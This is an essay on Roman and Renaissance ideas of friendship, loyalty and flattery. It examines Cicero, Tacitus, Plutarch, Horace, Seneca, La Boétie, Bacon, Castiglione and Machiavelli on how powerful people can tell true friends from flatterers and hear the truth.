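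Matius is less convincing about what he did. Cicero mentions that Matius was on his way to join Caesar at the start of the war. If Matius thought the war wrong, he needed to explain whether refusing to desert Caesar meant only keeping him company or also helping him to win. His claim that the games were a private matter is also hard to accept. They celebrated Caesar's victory, only months after his murder, in the name of an heir who wanted to take his place. Matius may have had the purest motives, but his act of friendship could still help that heir gain power over other people.

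### Was loyalty a virtue?

Konstan argues that Greek and Roman philosophers did not treat loyalty as a virtue of its own, though Matius seems a perfect example of it. One reason is that courage and justice are presumably admirable in any situation, but whether loyalty is admirable depends on its object, and loyalty to one person can require disloyalty to another. The other is that people who are loyal in the modern sense stand by someone without needing a reason that would convince others, while ancient philosophers expected such reasons. Montaigne could explain his love for his friend La Boétie only by saying "Because it was he, because it was I", and Konstan says that no classical philosopher spoke like this.

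His other reason is that duty and affection were enough to keep friends together. The Greeks and Romans tended to conclude that a friend who disappeared in a crisis had never been a friend, so they didn't need loyalty as a separate virtue to explain why real friends stayed.

One possible objection to Konstan is that Laelius, in section 65, calls *fides* the support of constancy in friendship, and both Falconer and Shuckburgh translate the word as "loyalty". Konstan takes *fides* to mean trustworthiness, without the emotional side of loyalty. That may be too strict here, because Laelius goes on to say that a naturally unsympathetic man cannot be loyal, which would be an odd thing to say about mere reliability. But Konstan's main point still holds, since Laelius never suggests that *fides* could oblige anyone to do wrong.

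Other Romans were less cautious than the philosophers. Laelius recalls (24) how a theatre audience stood and cheered when Pylades, a character in a play by Pacuvius, claimed to be his friend Orestes so that he could die in his place. Matius was closer to that audience than to Laelius. He gives many reasons why nobody should object to his grief for Caesar, but hardly any for having loved him, apart from calling him a man of extraordinary distinction.

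### The friends of Sejanus

Matius could at least argue with his critics by letter, but friends of Sejanus faced prosecution. Sejanus commanded the emperor Tiberius's guard and was for years the most powerful man in Rome after the emperor. Many people sought his friendship until Tiberius turned on him and had him killed in AD 31. One friend of Sejanus, whose name is lost, told the friends around him that he could not decide which was more pitiable, "to be accused for friendship's sake or to have to accuse a friend" (*Annals* 5.6, in the translation at Classical Wisdom). He then killed himself. Francis Bacon had to accuse a friend in 1601, when he helped to prosecute his former patron, the Earl of Essex.

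Tacitus reports in *The Annals* (2017, translated by A. S. Kline) that the next year, after the Senate convicted two men who admitted to only a slight friendship with Sejanus, they informed on others. Other people falsely denied having been his friends. But Marcus Terentius, an equestrian, told the Senate that he had been Sejanus's friend, had sought the friendship, and had been delighted to gain it (6.8).

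Terentius argued that people close to Sejanus had won the emperor's favour, while his enemies had lived in fear. They had been courting the emperor's fellow consul, his agent in public business and his future son-in-law, not just a man from the small town of Vulsinii. The gods, he said, had given Tiberius the right to judge whom to raise up, and left his subjects the honour of obeying. Prying into an emperor's secret plans was dangerous and might not uncover them. Terentius asked the Senate to consider Sejanus's sixteen years of service and not only his last day. He said it should punish plots against the state, but that the end of their friendships with Sejanus should clear him just as it cleared the emperor.

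Ash (2021), in *A Stylish Exit*, notes that Terentius moves from "I" to "we" as he speaks, which implicates his listeners too. She also quotes a shorter, neater version by the historian Cassius Dio, in which Terentius argues that if the emperor was right to have such a friend, Terentius had done no wrong, and if the emperor, who knew everything, had made a mistake, it was no wonder that Terentius had made it too. The speech in Tacitus is unlikely to be an exact record of what Terentius said, because it closely resembles one in another Roman history, where an officer refuses to deny his friendship with a man whom Alexander the Great has condemned.

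Terentius's speech was brave and clever, and the Senate exiled or executed his accusers, who also had earlier offences to answer for. But he was defending something different from what Matius defended. He says that he followed the emperor's choice and that a subject had no business judging it, but he does not say that he loved Sejanus or missed him. Laelius wanted people to choose their friends for their character, which was hardly possible when it was dangerous to think badly of the emperor's favourite.

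The prosecutions continued after his acquittal. By the end of the year Geminius, another equestrian, was dead on a charge of conspiracy, although Tacitus says that his friendship with Sejanus had not been serious. An old woman named Vitia was put to death for weeping over her executed son, whereas Matius had thought seventy-five years earlier that even a slave was free to grieve.

### How to leave a friend

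Cicero thought that people should usually end a friendship slowly. In sections 76 to 78 (in the translation on Perseus), Laelius explains when to follow Cato's advice to unstitch a friendship rather than tear it. If a friend's faults bring discredit on the people around him, they should gradually see less of him. If friends have only grown apart or disagree about politics, they should also take care not to become enemies, because it is disgraceful to be at war with someone you were once close to. If an old friend becomes abusive, it is better to put up with it, within reason, so that he is the one in the wrong. Only unbearable wrongdoing calls for an immediate break.

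Scipio broke with Quintus Pompeius, who had beaten Laelius to the consulship by pretending not to be a candidate, and drifted away from Metellus over politics. Laelius says Scipio did both calmly and without bitterness. Scipio also thought it was better to endure a bad friend than to plan for a quarrel (60). Laelius suggests testing friends beforehand, as people test horses (63), but admits that you can only test a friend by being friends with him.

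These rules were easy for Scipio to follow, because he lost very little when he dropped another senator. Quintus Tubero, who deserted Gracchus, was also well placed, because he was one of the young men whose affection Laelius found comforting in old age. Matius was rich enough to turn down Caesar's rewards, and hoped to retire to Rhodes. Blossius, who had fewer connections of his own at Rome, ended up in a foreign war.

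Slow withdrawal at least gave a dependant time to find another patron before the first one took offence. A freedman did not have even this choice, since the law bound him to his patron for life. Cicero's exception was hardest on the most vulnerable dependants, because it required them to leave at once when a patron was behaving at his worst and was probably most dangerous to offend. While Sejanus was in power, friends who left him joined the enemies who lived in fear of him, and once he was dead it was too late to leave.

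## How could a powerful person tell a friend from a flatterer?

A powerful Roman could learn most from friends willing to displease him, but few people took that risk. Cicero and Plutarch both thought a careful man could tell a friend from a flatterer, and Plutarch offered a long series of tests. These expose clumsy flatterers, but a clever one could pass most of them, and a sincere dependant with good manners might fail.

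Most of a patron's callers wanted something from him, and a caller who was fond of him behaved much like one who needed a loan. Both came early, listened attentively and praised his speeches. The fond caller could prove his affection by telling the patron something unwelcome but, unlike flattery, this might lose him the patron's help in court.

### Cicero on compliance and flattery

In Cicero's dialogue (88–89), Laelius says that friends often have to advise and rebuke each other. He knows that people resent it, and quotes a line by his friend Terence: "Complaisance gets us friends, plain speaking, hate." He agrees that truth is troublesome if it makes people hate you, but thinks compliance does much more harm, because it lets a friend rush headlong into ruin. He most blames the man who won't listen to the truth and lets compliance ruin him.

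Terence's word for compliance is *obsequium*, which Falconer notes usually had a good sense. A freedman also owed *obsequium* to his patron. Laelius gladly uses the word for ordinary courtesy, as long as it involves no flattery. He says flattery is unworthy of a free man, let alone a friend, because "we live in one way with a tyrant and in another with a friend". A freedman, whose patron could have him sent away from Rome for an offence, must have found it harder to see where courtesy should stop.

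Laelius also quotes Cato's remark that bitter enemies do some men more good than sweet-natured friends, since the enemies often tell the truth and the friends never do (90). Laelius finds it absurd that people are annoyed at being corrected and not at what they did wrong.

Laelius's example of a flatterer is Gnatho, a hanger-on in one of Terence's comedies, who has told himself to agree with everything, even saying no when the other man says no. Laelius adds that many such flatterers have higher birth and fortune than Gnatho, and are more dangerous because their position gives weight to what they say (93–94), so a senator could not protect himself simply by distrusting his poorer friends.

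Laelius is confident that care will separate the flatterer from the friend. He argues that even a public assembly, made up of very ignorant men, can usually tell a smooth-tongued politician from a steady one. His example is Gaius Papirius, who had recently used flattery to seek support for a law letting tribunes stand for re-election. Scipio and Laelius spoke against it, and the people voted it down (95–96). This is weak evidence. Falconer notes that the law later passed, and Laelius assumes that his opponent was the flatterer. The assembly had also heard speakers on both sides, whereas a great man at his own dinner table might hear only one side.

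He is more persuasive about the people who enjoy flattery. He says that the man who listens most readily to flatterers is the one who already flatters himself (97). Many people want a reputation for virtue more than they want virtue, and they take empty compliments as proof of their virtue. In the same comedy, a boastful soldier asks Gnatho whether the courtesan Thais sent him many thanks, and Gnatho answers "millions" when "many" would have been enough. Laelius points out that nobody would find such parasites funny if there were no boastful soldiers for them to flatter (98).

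But Laelius also says that flattery can hurt only the person who accepts and enjoys it. That might be true of a private man, but a ruler who enjoys flattery can hurt many other people, as Seneca recognised. He describes men who have heard so much flattery that they no longer know the truth, and who start useless wars and shed many other people's blood before their own (6.30).

Near the end of Cicero's *De amicitia* (99), Laelius describes a flatterer whom even sensible people may miss. He pretends to disagree, keeps up the argument for a while and finally gives in, so that the person he is flattering believes he has won by understanding the matter better. Anyone who trusts only friends who argue with him will trust this flatterer too. Laelius tells his listeners to be on their guard but does not explain how to recognize such a man.

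### Plutarch and the man who changes when you do

Plutarch's *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* (*How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*, translated by Frank Babbitt, 1927) tries to answer this question. Plutarch addressed it to his friend Philopappus, a patron of art and literature descended from the kings of Commagene, in Asia Minor. Babbitt thinks it is easy to infer that Philopappus needed the warning. If so, Plutarch gave it tactfully, without accusing him of anything.

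Plutarch worries about the flatterer who is usually sober, always busy and anxious to share every secret, and who plays the part of a friend as gravely as a tragic actor. He is less concerned with the hungry guest who watches the sundial for dinner time. Flatterers gather around powerful men and leave when those men lose their power. Losing his position would therefore show a man who his flatterers were, but by then he would need real friends and have no time to find any. Plutarch's advice is to test a friend before you need him, as you would test a coin before you have to spend it.

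Plutarch does not find pleasant company and praise suspicious in themselves, since friends enjoy being together, and someone who praises gladly is easier to believe when he finds fault. So he looks first for a constant character, because the flatterer takes on the tastes of whoever he is pursuing. The flatterer hunts with a huntsman, grows a long beard and talks about Plato's triangles with a scholar, and shaves the beard off when he meets a rich drinker. When Plato visited Syracuse and its tyrant Dionysius took up philosophy, people drawing geometrical figures filled the palace with dust. Once Plato fell out of favour, they all went back to wine and foolish talk. Plutarch says that Plato himself was the same man in Syracuse as in Athens.

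A powerful man can test for flattery by pretending to change his mind (8). If he criticises a friend, the flatterer will say he has disliked the man for a long time. If he later praises the same friend, the flatterer will be delighted. If he talks of retiring, the flatterer will say they should both have left public life years ago, but if he then decides to stay, the flatterer will call retirement inglorious.

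This test would catch Gnatho at once, but not Laelius's sly flatterer, who would object for a day or two and then let his patron convince him. It would reveal little about a man attached to one patron with settled tastes, because he would never have any reason to change. It also requires the patron to lie to his friends.

Plutarch also observes that the flatterer copies faults more readily than virtues, because sharing a man's faults seems to show how much he loves him. When Dionysius was losing his sight, his courtiers imitated him by bumping into each other at dinner and knocking over the dishes. Plutarch knew a man who divorced his wife because his friend had done the same, and who was then caught visiting her in secret. When the flatterer imitates something good, he takes care to do it less well, saying, for example, that he rides fairly well but his patron is a Centaur.

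### What praise is worth

Plutarch compares the friend to a doctor, who gives pleasant or foul medicines depending on which will do the patient good, while the flatterer gives only pleasant ones. Plutarch recalls that the Spartan king Agesilaus liked praise from people who were also willing to blame him.

Some invented figures show why Agesilaus was right. Suppose that half of a patron's speeches are good and half are bad. A candid friend praises 90% of the good ones and, out of kindness or poor judgement, 20% of the bad ones. A flatterer praises them all. Out of 100 speeches, the candid friend will praise 45 good ones and 10 bad ones, so when he praises a speech, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to about 82%. The flatterer's praise leaves it at 50%. If the patron doesn't know which of the two he is listening to, and thinks each equally likely, praise raises the chance to only about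 61%, so he learns much less even when the praise comes from a candid friend.

The patron would learn much more from criticism than from praise. In this example the flatterer never criticises, so one criticism would prove that the speaker was the candid friend, and there would be an 89% chance that the speech was bad. Five compliments in a row would make it about 95% likely that the man was a flatterer. These inferences hold only if flatterers praise everything, and Plutarch knew of some who didn't. A flatterer who criticised now and then would soon gain a reputation for honesty.

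### False frankness

Plutarch thinks the flatterer's worst trick is to imitate frank speech, since everybody thinks of it as the language of friendship. He advises paying attention to what the person criticises (17). A flatterer is fierce about a badly placed piece of furniture, a neglected haircut or a dog that needs more care, but says nothing when the man he is flattering insults his wife, neglects his children or wastes his money. Asked to read a wretched piece of writing, he complains that the paper is rough. The courtiers of one of the Ptolemies, the kings of Egypt, would argue with him until midnight about an obscure word or a line of verse, but none opposed his cruelty. Plutarch compares this to using a surgeon's lancet to trim the hair and nails of a patient with tumours.

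This is probably the most practical of Plutarch's tests, because a patron only has to remember what his friends have complained of over the past year. But flatterers can pass it by attacking a serious fault that he doesn't have. Plutarch describes a senator who stood up before the emperor Tiberius and announced that free men ought to speak frankly. Once everyone was silent, he accused Tiberius of neglecting his health and wearing himself out for the Romans day and night. The orator Cassius Severus remarked that so much frankness would kill the man.

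Plutarch thinks one of the more harmful kinds of flattery is to accuse people of the opposite of their real vice. Petronius reproached the extravagant Nero for being mean. Antony's friends told him off for being cold and haughty to Cleopatra, who they said was wasting away for love of him. Antony enjoyed these rebukes more than praise, and they pushed him further towards her. Because the rebukes were forceful and concerned something very serious, Antony would have had to know that he wasn't cold towards Cleopatra to see through them.

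Other flatterers avoid praise and ask for advice. They tell the great man that they have closer friends but none so wise, then treat whatever he says as an oracle. Plutarch suggests testing such a flatterer by giving him absurd advice, or making senseless corrections to his writing, to see whether he objects. Most flatterers would probably fail this test, although some would endure a lot to seem sincere. King Mithridates fancied himself as a doctor, and some of his companions let him operate on and cauterise them.

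### Anger, other friends and dirty work

Another test depends on Plutarch's view that the soul has a rational side, which loves what is honourable, and an irrational, emotional side. A friend speaks to the first and a flatterer to the second. The flatterer tells an angry patron to punish someone, and a patron who wants something to buy it. Since strong emotions make it hard to judge, Plutarch recommends watching for the same behaviour in small matters. For example, when a man has promised a friend a loan and wants to back out but is ashamed to, the flatterer reminds him how many expenses he has.

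A man has to recognise his own greed or cowardice before he can notice someone encouraging it. Plutarch admits this, and begins his essay by warning that self-love prevents people from judging themselves honestly. The test is therefore most useful to people who already know their faults, though they need it least. A clever flatterer can also appeal to reason by admiring the good sense of a patron who is proud of his self-control.

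Plutarch thinks the difference shows most clearly in how someone treats your other friends. A friend wants you to have many friends. The flatterer fears comparison with better men and tries to keep them away, like a bad painter of cockerels who had his servant chase off any real ones that came near the picture. If he can't get rid of them, he shows them great respect in public and slanders them in private. Medius, the leader of Alexander the Great's flatterers, taught the others that a slander would leave a scar even if the victim recovered. Plutarch blames such men for the deaths of Callisthenes, Parmenio and Philotas at Alexander's hands.

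A patron would learn nothing from the public show of respect, but he would know who had spoken against whom, because the slanders were meant for him. He could not condemn every accuser, since an honest friend might have to warn him about a dishonest one. He would have to look into the accusation and hear the accused man's answer. This takes more trouble than most of Plutarch's tests, but it does not require guessing anyone's motives.

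The services a man performs can also show whether he is a friend or a flatterer. Plutarch says that friends often help in secret. The philosopher Arcesilaus, visiting a sick friend and finding him penniless, slipped money under his pillow while rearranging it. But a patron can hardly judge people by favours he never hears about, and he can learn more from what they refuse. The flatterer makes excuses when a task is hard or dangerous but will do anything disreputable. The Athenian general Phocion refused Antipater, the ruler of Macedon, telling him, "You cannot use me as both friend and flatterer". A flatterer would find this refusal hard to imitate, because if the request was serious, he could lose the favour he was flattering for. But a patron who made a shameful request as a test would break Laelius's rule that friends should not ask for such things.

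### How to tell a great man the truth

Plutarch devotes the last part of the essay to frank speech. Babbitt comments that it had once been every Athenian citizen's birthright but was probably safer to practise in private in Plutarch's time, and Plutarch's rules suggest the same.

The speaker should not seem to have a grievance of his own. After Plato fell out with the tyrant Dionysius, he asked for an interview. Dionysius expected a long complaint, but Plato spoke about Aeschines, a companion of Socrates who had sailed to Sicily to discuss philosophy and whom Dionysius had ignored. Dionysius embraced Plato and afterwards treated Aeschines with honour. The speaker should also avoid mockery. In another story about Dionysius, someone asked what kind of bronze was best. Antiphon answered that it was the kind the Athenians had used for their statues of two tyrant-killers, and Dionysius had him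 executed.

The timing of frank criticism matters as much as its tone. Nobody should rebuke a friend over wine. People need frankness most when they are successful, while someone in trouble needs comfort, since he already knows from the trouble itself that he was wrong. Two companions of King Perseus of Macedon did the opposite. They agreed with him about everything while he prospered, and after the Romans beat him at Pydna they constantly reminded him of his mistakes, until he stabbed them both to death.

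Plutarch wants rebukes to be private and mild. He recommends praising a man first, including yourself in the criticism, and saving frankness for serious faults, as a doctor saves an expensive drug. He advises against leaving while the man is still smarting. He also suggests criticising somebody else for the same fault, as his teacher Ammonius did after noticing that his students had eaten too large a lunch. Ammonius had a servant beaten for being unable to lunch without wine, and glanced at the students while he gave the order. Plutarch admires his tact, but the servant was beaten to spare the students' feelings.

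These rules are sensible and would help an adviser survive, but they also make honest criticism harder to recognise. A rebuke that begins with praise, comes in private and attributes the fault to a noble motive sounds much like the false frankness that Plutarch has just exposed, so the patron must judge whether it contains anything he did not want to hear. Flatterers can also use the rules against honest men. When the young King Ptolemy V nodded off in front of an embassy, his tutor Aristomenes slapped him awake. The king's flatterers said that they would have corrected him in private, and Ptolemy sent Aristomenes a cup of poison.

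### Horace's advice to Lollius

Plutarch wrote mainly for the person being flattered. In letter 1.18 of *The Epistles* (2005, translated by A. S. Kline), Horace writes to someone who might be suspected of flattery, young Lollius, who was outspoken and would hate to be taken for a hanger-on.

Horace says that a friend differs from a hanger-on as a wife does from a prostitute, but that rudeness is the opposite fault to servility and perhaps a worse one, and that virtue lies between them. The servile guest watches for the rich man's nod and repeats his words like a schoolboy saying a lesson. The boor shaves his head, leaves his teeth black and thinks that rudeness is honesty. He would rather die than keep his opinions to himself, even on trivial questions such as whether Castor or Dolichos is more skilful or which road to take to Brundisium.

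In practice, Horace's middle course is much closer to compliance. Lollius should not pry into his patron's secrets, and should keep any he learns even when drunk or angry. He should not praise his own tastes or criticise other people's. If his patron wants to go hunting, Lollius must put away his poetry and go too. Horace softens this by pointing out that Lollius is strong, fast and good with weapons, so he may well enjoy it. Plutarch later gave joining a huntsman in the chase as an example of how flatterers behave, so a patron who applied his test to Lollius might easily have mistaken good manners for flattery.

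Horace also warns that a rich friend will loathe in Lollius the vices he has himself, often ten times over. The friend may tell Lollius, almost truthfully, that his own wealth allows for some foolishness and that a man with less money should not compete. Drinkers will hate Lollius if he refuses a glass, and cheerful people will hate him if he looks sad. Horace never explains how to tell a powerful friend that he is making a serious mistake, which Laelius thought a friend's duty. He says instead that courting such a friend seems pleasant to people who have never tried it, and that those who have tried it dread it. He ends by wishing for books, food for the year, and the chance to live his own life.

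### Augustus and his dead friends

In *On Favours* (6.29–30), Seneca gives the weaker friend a reason to speak frankly, which is that honesty can repay a favour. He says that a benefactor who has everything else still lacks someone to tell him the truth. A poor man who could never return a gift of money could repay him by being honest.

Seneca's example is Demaratus, a Spartan at the court of the Persian king Xerxes. As Xerxes prepared to invade Greece, everybody else told him that the Greeks would run away or that the sea was too small for his fleet. Demaratus told him that his army was too big to control and that three hundred men would hold it up at a mountain pass. The speech is too accurate to be genuine. In Seneca's account, Xerxes thanked Demaratus after the defeat and let him choose a reward, and Demaratus asked to ride into Sardis in a chariot, wearing the upright tiara of a king.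 Seneca pities a nation in which the only man who told the king the truth could not be honest with himself.

Seneca's other example is Augustus, who banished his daughter Julia for adultery and, in his anger, made the details public. Augustus was later ashamed of this, and often said that none of it would have happened if either Agrippa or Maecenas had been alive. He had replaced lost legions and fleets within days, Seneca says, but he never replaced these two. Yet Seneca doubts that they usually told Augustus the truth, and thinks that if they had lived, they would have kept quiet like everyone else. He says kings like to credit the dead with frankness because there is no longer any danger of hearing it from them (6.32).

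Seneca may be too cynical here, although he knew how courtiers behaved. In *The Life of Augustus, 66*, Suetonius reports that Augustus sometimes found Agrippa impatient and Maecenas unable to keep a secret. Agrippa once gave up everything and went to Mytilene because he suspected that Augustus had cooled towards him and preferred Marcellus. He was evidently willing to displease Augustus, as a flatterer would hardly be, though this does not prove that he would have stopped him from publishing the scandal.

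The same chapter of Suetonius shows why a ruler could not make frankness safe just by wanting it. Augustus had fallen out with another friend, Gallus, and accusers and the Senate then hounded Gallus until he killed himself. Augustus wept, and complained that he alone could not be as angry with his friends as he chose. An ordinary man could lose his temper with a friend and make up the next day, but when Augustus lost his, other people rushed to punish the friend.

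Friends who know this, even honest ones, will be careful. In the earlier illustration, the candid friend praised 20% of bad speeches. If he became frightened and praised 60% of them, his praise would raise the chance that a speech was good to only 60%, slightly less than praise from a man who was equally likely to be a friend or a flatterer. The patron could have chosen his friend correctly and still be unable to rely on what he said.

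Rewarding frankness does not solve the problem either, because flatterers will then imitate it, as the senator did for Tiberius. A ruler could reward people who turn out to be right, as Xerxes did, but only after events have shown who they are, and by then Xerxes had lost a war. It helps to have some evidence that doesn't come from people who want his favour. Plutarch quotes the philosopher Carneades as saying that the sons of kings learn nothing properly except riding. Their tutors praise them and their wrestling partners let them win, but a horse throws anyone who can't ride.

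Political advice rarely produces results as quickly as riding a horse does. As long as a patron can take away a man's living, he has some reason to doubt that man's praise, and later writers of advice for princes had to start from the same problem. A patron can reduce this doubt by giving his friends enough to live on and making clear that he will not take it back. Maecenas came close to this with Horace, who felt secure enough to stay away for months and offer to return everything he had been given.

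## Could a prince have a friend?

Rulers grew fond of some of their subjects, but writers who knew politics well disagreed about whether this could be friendship. Cicero and the French judge Étienne de La Boétie thought a tyrant had no friends. Francis Bacon thought even hard, selfish rulers needed friends so badly that they risked their safety to have them. Castiglione, Machiavelli and Erasmus worried more about how a prince could hear the truth from people who depended on his favour.

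### Tyrants and the people around them

In sections 52 to 54 of Cicero's dialogue on friendship, Laelius asks who would accept unlimited wealth on condition that he loved nobody and nobody loved him. Tyrants live like this, he says, because nobody can love a man he fears, or a man who he knows fears him. People pretend to be a tyrant's friends while he is in power, and when he falls he finds out how few real friends he has. Tarquin, the last king of Rome, is supposed to have said in exile that he had learned which of his friends were true and which were false only when he could no longer repay either.

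Laelius is surprised that a man as arrogant as Tarquin had any friends. But if the story is accurate, Tarquin had evidently found some true ones, so it shows only that a tyrant can't tell who his friends are while he still has favours to give. Laelius extends the point to the very rich and successful, whose wealth often shuts out faithful friends. He finds it absurd that such men buy horses, slaves and expensive plate but take no trouble to get friends, which he calls the best furniture of life.

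La Boétie developed the argument in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. His friend Montaigne says in *Of Friendship* that La Boétie wrote the *Discourse* in his early youth, in honour of liberty and against tyrants. According to Liberty Fund's *Étienne de la Boétie, "The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude"*, scholars still argue about how much Montaigne contributed to it, partly because it fits badly with La Boétie's career as a judge and officer of the state.

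La Boétie thought one man could control a whole country because so many people profited from his rule. He did not credit the tyrant's guards, since Roman guards had killed more emperors than they had saved. In his account, five or six people have the tyrant's ear and share his pleasures and plunder. Six hundred profit under these six, and the six hundred have six thousand under them, whom they put in charge of provinces and money. Below them come many thousands more, until almost as many people gain from the tyranny as would like to be free.

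La Boétie thinks the six at the top are the least free people in the country. A peasant or a craftsman only has to do what he is told. A favourite has to guess what the tyrant wants before he asks, give up his own tastes for the tyrant's, and watch the tyrant's voice, gestures and eyes. He does this for money, but the tyrant can take it back and has most reason to ruin the rich. La Boétie takes examples from Nero's reign. Seneca and Burrus tried to restrain Nero and came to bad ends, but so did his mother Agrippina, who had committed murder to make him emperor, and his wife Poppaea, whom he adored.

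La Boétie gives two reasons why a tyrant cannot have friends. Friends trust each other's character, and nobody can trust a cruel and faithless man. Friendship also needs equality, and the tyrant has no equals. Even thieves come closer to friendship, he says, because they share the loot as partners.

The first reason applies only to bad rulers, but the second applies to every king, however kind. It goes further than Cicero, whose Laelius thought a greater man could put himself on a level with a lesser one. Scipio could do this because his friends were senators with positions of their own. Even if a king behaved as an equal at dinner, both men would know that he could have his friend arrested in the morning.

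### Bacon's kings and their partners in care

In "Of Friendship" (*The Essays*, 1625), Bacon says the main benefit of friendship is that a man can unburden his heart to a friend. Princes stand too far above their subjects to do this unless they raise people to be "almost equals to themselves", which Bacon admits often turns out badly. Modern languages call such people favourites, but he prefers a Roman name, *participes curarum*, sharers of cares, because he thinks it gives the true reason for having them.

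He gives five Roman examples:

- Sulla raised Pompey so high that Pompey told him more people worshipped the rising sun than the setting one.
- Julius Caesar named Decimus Brutus in his will as an heir in reserve. When bad omens and his wife's dream made Caesar think of sending the Senate home, Brutus talked him into going, and the conspirators killed him there.
- Augustus made Agrippa so great that Maecenas told him he must either marry his daughter to Agrippa or kill him.
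- Tiberius called Sejanus his friend in a letter, and the Senate dedicated an altar to their friendship.
- Septimius Severus forced his eldest son to marry the daughter of Plautianus, often took Plautianus's side against the son, and wrote to the Senate that he hoped Plautianus would outlive him.

Bacon argues that these rulers must have found their happiness incomplete without a friend. Kindness might explain their behaviour if they had been as good-natured as Trajan or Marcus Aurelius, but in his view they were shrewd, severe and extremely fond of themselves. They also had wives, sons and nephews for company.

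This is good evidence that rulers wanted friends, but much weaker evidence that they got them. Decimus Brutus, whom Caesar thought a friend, helped to kill him. Bacon concentrates on the danger to the prince, but these friendships were also dangerous for the favourites. Tiberius had Sejanus killed, and Severus's son had Plautianus killed. Only Agrippa's case can be called a success, and even then Maecenas had told Augustus that he must either marry his daughter to Agrippa or kill him.

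Bacon still has a point that confiding in nobody harms a ruler. He quotes the historian Commines, who thought that Duke Charles the Bold of Burgundy damaged his mind late in life by keeping his worst troubles secret. Bacon says people with no friend to open their hearts to are "cannibals of their own hearts". He also thinks that talking helps a man to think, even if his friend has no advice to give, and that a friend's criticism is the best remedy for self-flattery. A man who consults different people on different matters risks getting advice that serves the adviser's own ends, or that solves one problem but makes another worse. A close friend knows all his affairs and will notice when advice has these faults.

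Bacon is more cynical in "Of Followers and Friends", from *The Essays or Counsels Civil and Moral*. He says that there is little friendship in the world, "and least of all between equals", and that what there is exists between superior and inferior, "whose fortunes may comprehend the one the other". He seems to mean that equals are rivals, while a great man and his follower rise and fall together. La Boétie thought inequality made friendship impossible, whereas Bacon thought it removed the most common reason for friends to fall out. But a follower who shares his master's fortunes has a reason to keep him in power, and may do so without caring for him or telling him the truth.

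### The courtier's sweetened cup

Baldassare Castiglione spent his life in the service of princes. His *Book of the Courtier* (1528), which Thomas Hoby translated into English in 1561, is a set of conversations at the court of Urbino about what makes a perfect courtier. In Book 2 of the Project Gutenberg translation, Federico Fregoso explains how to talk to a prince, but apologises for using the word "conversation" because it implies a kind of equality that seems impossible between a lord and his inferior.

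Federico wants the courtier to love and almost adore his prince, and to shape his wishes and habits to the prince's liking. Pietro da Napoli objects that Federico has described "a noble flatterer". Federico answers that flatterers do not love their princes, and that he means only wishes that are right or morally neutral, such as a fondness for some game. In such things the courtier should make himself like what he naturally dislikes, so that his lord expects something pleasant whenever the courtier appears.

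The rest of Federico's advice is mostly about not seeming to want anything. The courtier should hardly ever ask for favours for himself. He should accept them a little reluctantly, so that the prince presses them on him and feels that he values them more. When he asks on someone else's behalf, he should leave out whatever might displease. Federico's reason is that a lord who has refused an eager request may assume that the man who made it resents him, and so begin to hate him. The courtier should also not bring bad news.

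Vincenzo Calmeta objects that princes favour pushy men, and that he can't think of anyone who has risen by modesty. Federico replies that some princes are better than that, and that a courtier serving a wicked one should leave, though not during a war or while his lord is in trouble. Calmeta says that countless reasons keep a gentleman with a patron once he has begun to serve him. Federico says that nobody has to obey a dishonourable order, but he allows that a man may sometimes kill ten thousand people in his lord's service without doing wrong. When Gaspar Pallavicino asks how to tell what is really good from what only seems so, Federico declines to answer.

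Federico is just as cautious about using one's own judgement. A Roman commander, Crassus Mucianus, asked an Athenian engineer for the larger of two masts to make a battering ram. The engineer sent the smaller one, which was better for the job, and Mucianus had him flogged to death for giving advice when he should have obeyed. Federico concludes that one should follow a severe prince's orders to the letter.

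In Book 4, Ottaviano Fregoso, Federico's brother, says that dancing, singing and clever talk would be mostly vanity if they led to nothing else. He thinks the courtier should use them to win his prince's favour so completely that he can always tell him the truth "without fear or risk of giving offence". Princes, he argues, lack truthful friends more than anything else. Their enemies won't correct them, and their friends turn into flatterers to keep their places. After years of obedience and praise, princes decide that ruling is easy, and if a stern philosopher showed them what virtue was, they would loathe him like a snake.

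The courtier has to entertain the prince with music, horses and verses while slipping in some lesson about justice or self-control. Ottaviano compares him to a doctor who smears something sweet on the rim of a cup before giving a child bitter medicine. In Ottaviano's view, anyone who uses the same charm to corrupt a prince deserves the worst punishment there is, because he has poisoned the public fountain instead of one man's cup.

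Winning favour this way could easily defeat its purpose, which was to let the courtier tell his prince the truth. A man who has trained himself for years to enjoy what his prince enjoys, and never to bring bad news, is badly prepared to tell him that he is about to start a ruinous war. Each unwelcome truth also uses up some of the favour that makes it safe to speak. A courtier can always find a reason to save his favour for something more important, and if he keeps doing this, nobody can tell him from a flatterer, perhaps not even himself.

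Ottaviano seems to know this. When the Duchess asks what he would tell a prince whose complete favour he had won, he laughs. He says that if he had the favour of a certain prince he knows, and told him freely what he thought, he fears he "should soon lose it".

Giuliano de' Medici raises a more practical objection. A courtier young enough to joust and dance won't know enough to teach a prince, and one old enough to teach him will look ridiculous dancing. Ottaviano replies that an old courtier can still judge the things he used to do. He also concedes that some princes are like barren sand, in which no seed will grow. His models are Aristotle, who he thinks made Alexander the Great wise and humane, and Plato, who gave up on the tyrant Dionysius. He warns against the example of Callisthenes, who told Alexander the truth without any courtliness and lost his life without doing any good.

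The best argument for Castiglione's method is that an honest man whom the prince has killed or dismissed can't help him, while a tactful one might. The method should work best with a young, fairly decent prince, on matters he does not yet care much about, and is least likely to work when he badly wants to do something wrong. Castiglione experienced this himself. According to Encyclopedia.com's *The Book of the Courtier*, Pope Clement VII sent him as ambassador to the emperor Charles V in 1524, and he watched the tension between pope and emperor grow. Charles thought highly of him, but Charles's troops sacked Rome in 1527.

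### Advice without friendship

Kapust's *Without "Superfluous Ornament"* (2018), a chapter in his history of flattery in political thought, treats Castiglione and Machiavelli together and has "the Performance of Counsel" in its subtitle. The phrase obviously suits Castiglione's courtier, but it also suits Machiavelli, who tells Lorenzo de' Medici in the dedication of *The Prince* that he has not decorated the book with fine phrases. Machiavelli had lost his post when the Medici returned to power and hoped they would employ him again, so his plain speaking was also a way of asking for favour.

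In chapter 23 of *The Prince*, Machiavelli says that a prince can guard against flatterers only by letting people know that the truth does not offend him. But if everyone may tell him the truth, they stop respecting him. Machiavelli therefore advises the prince to choose a few wise men and let only them speak freely, and only about what he asks. The prince should ask them about everything, listen patiently, make it clear that the more freely they speak, the better he will like them, and show anger if he finds that someone has held back the truth. He should then decide alone and stick to his decision.

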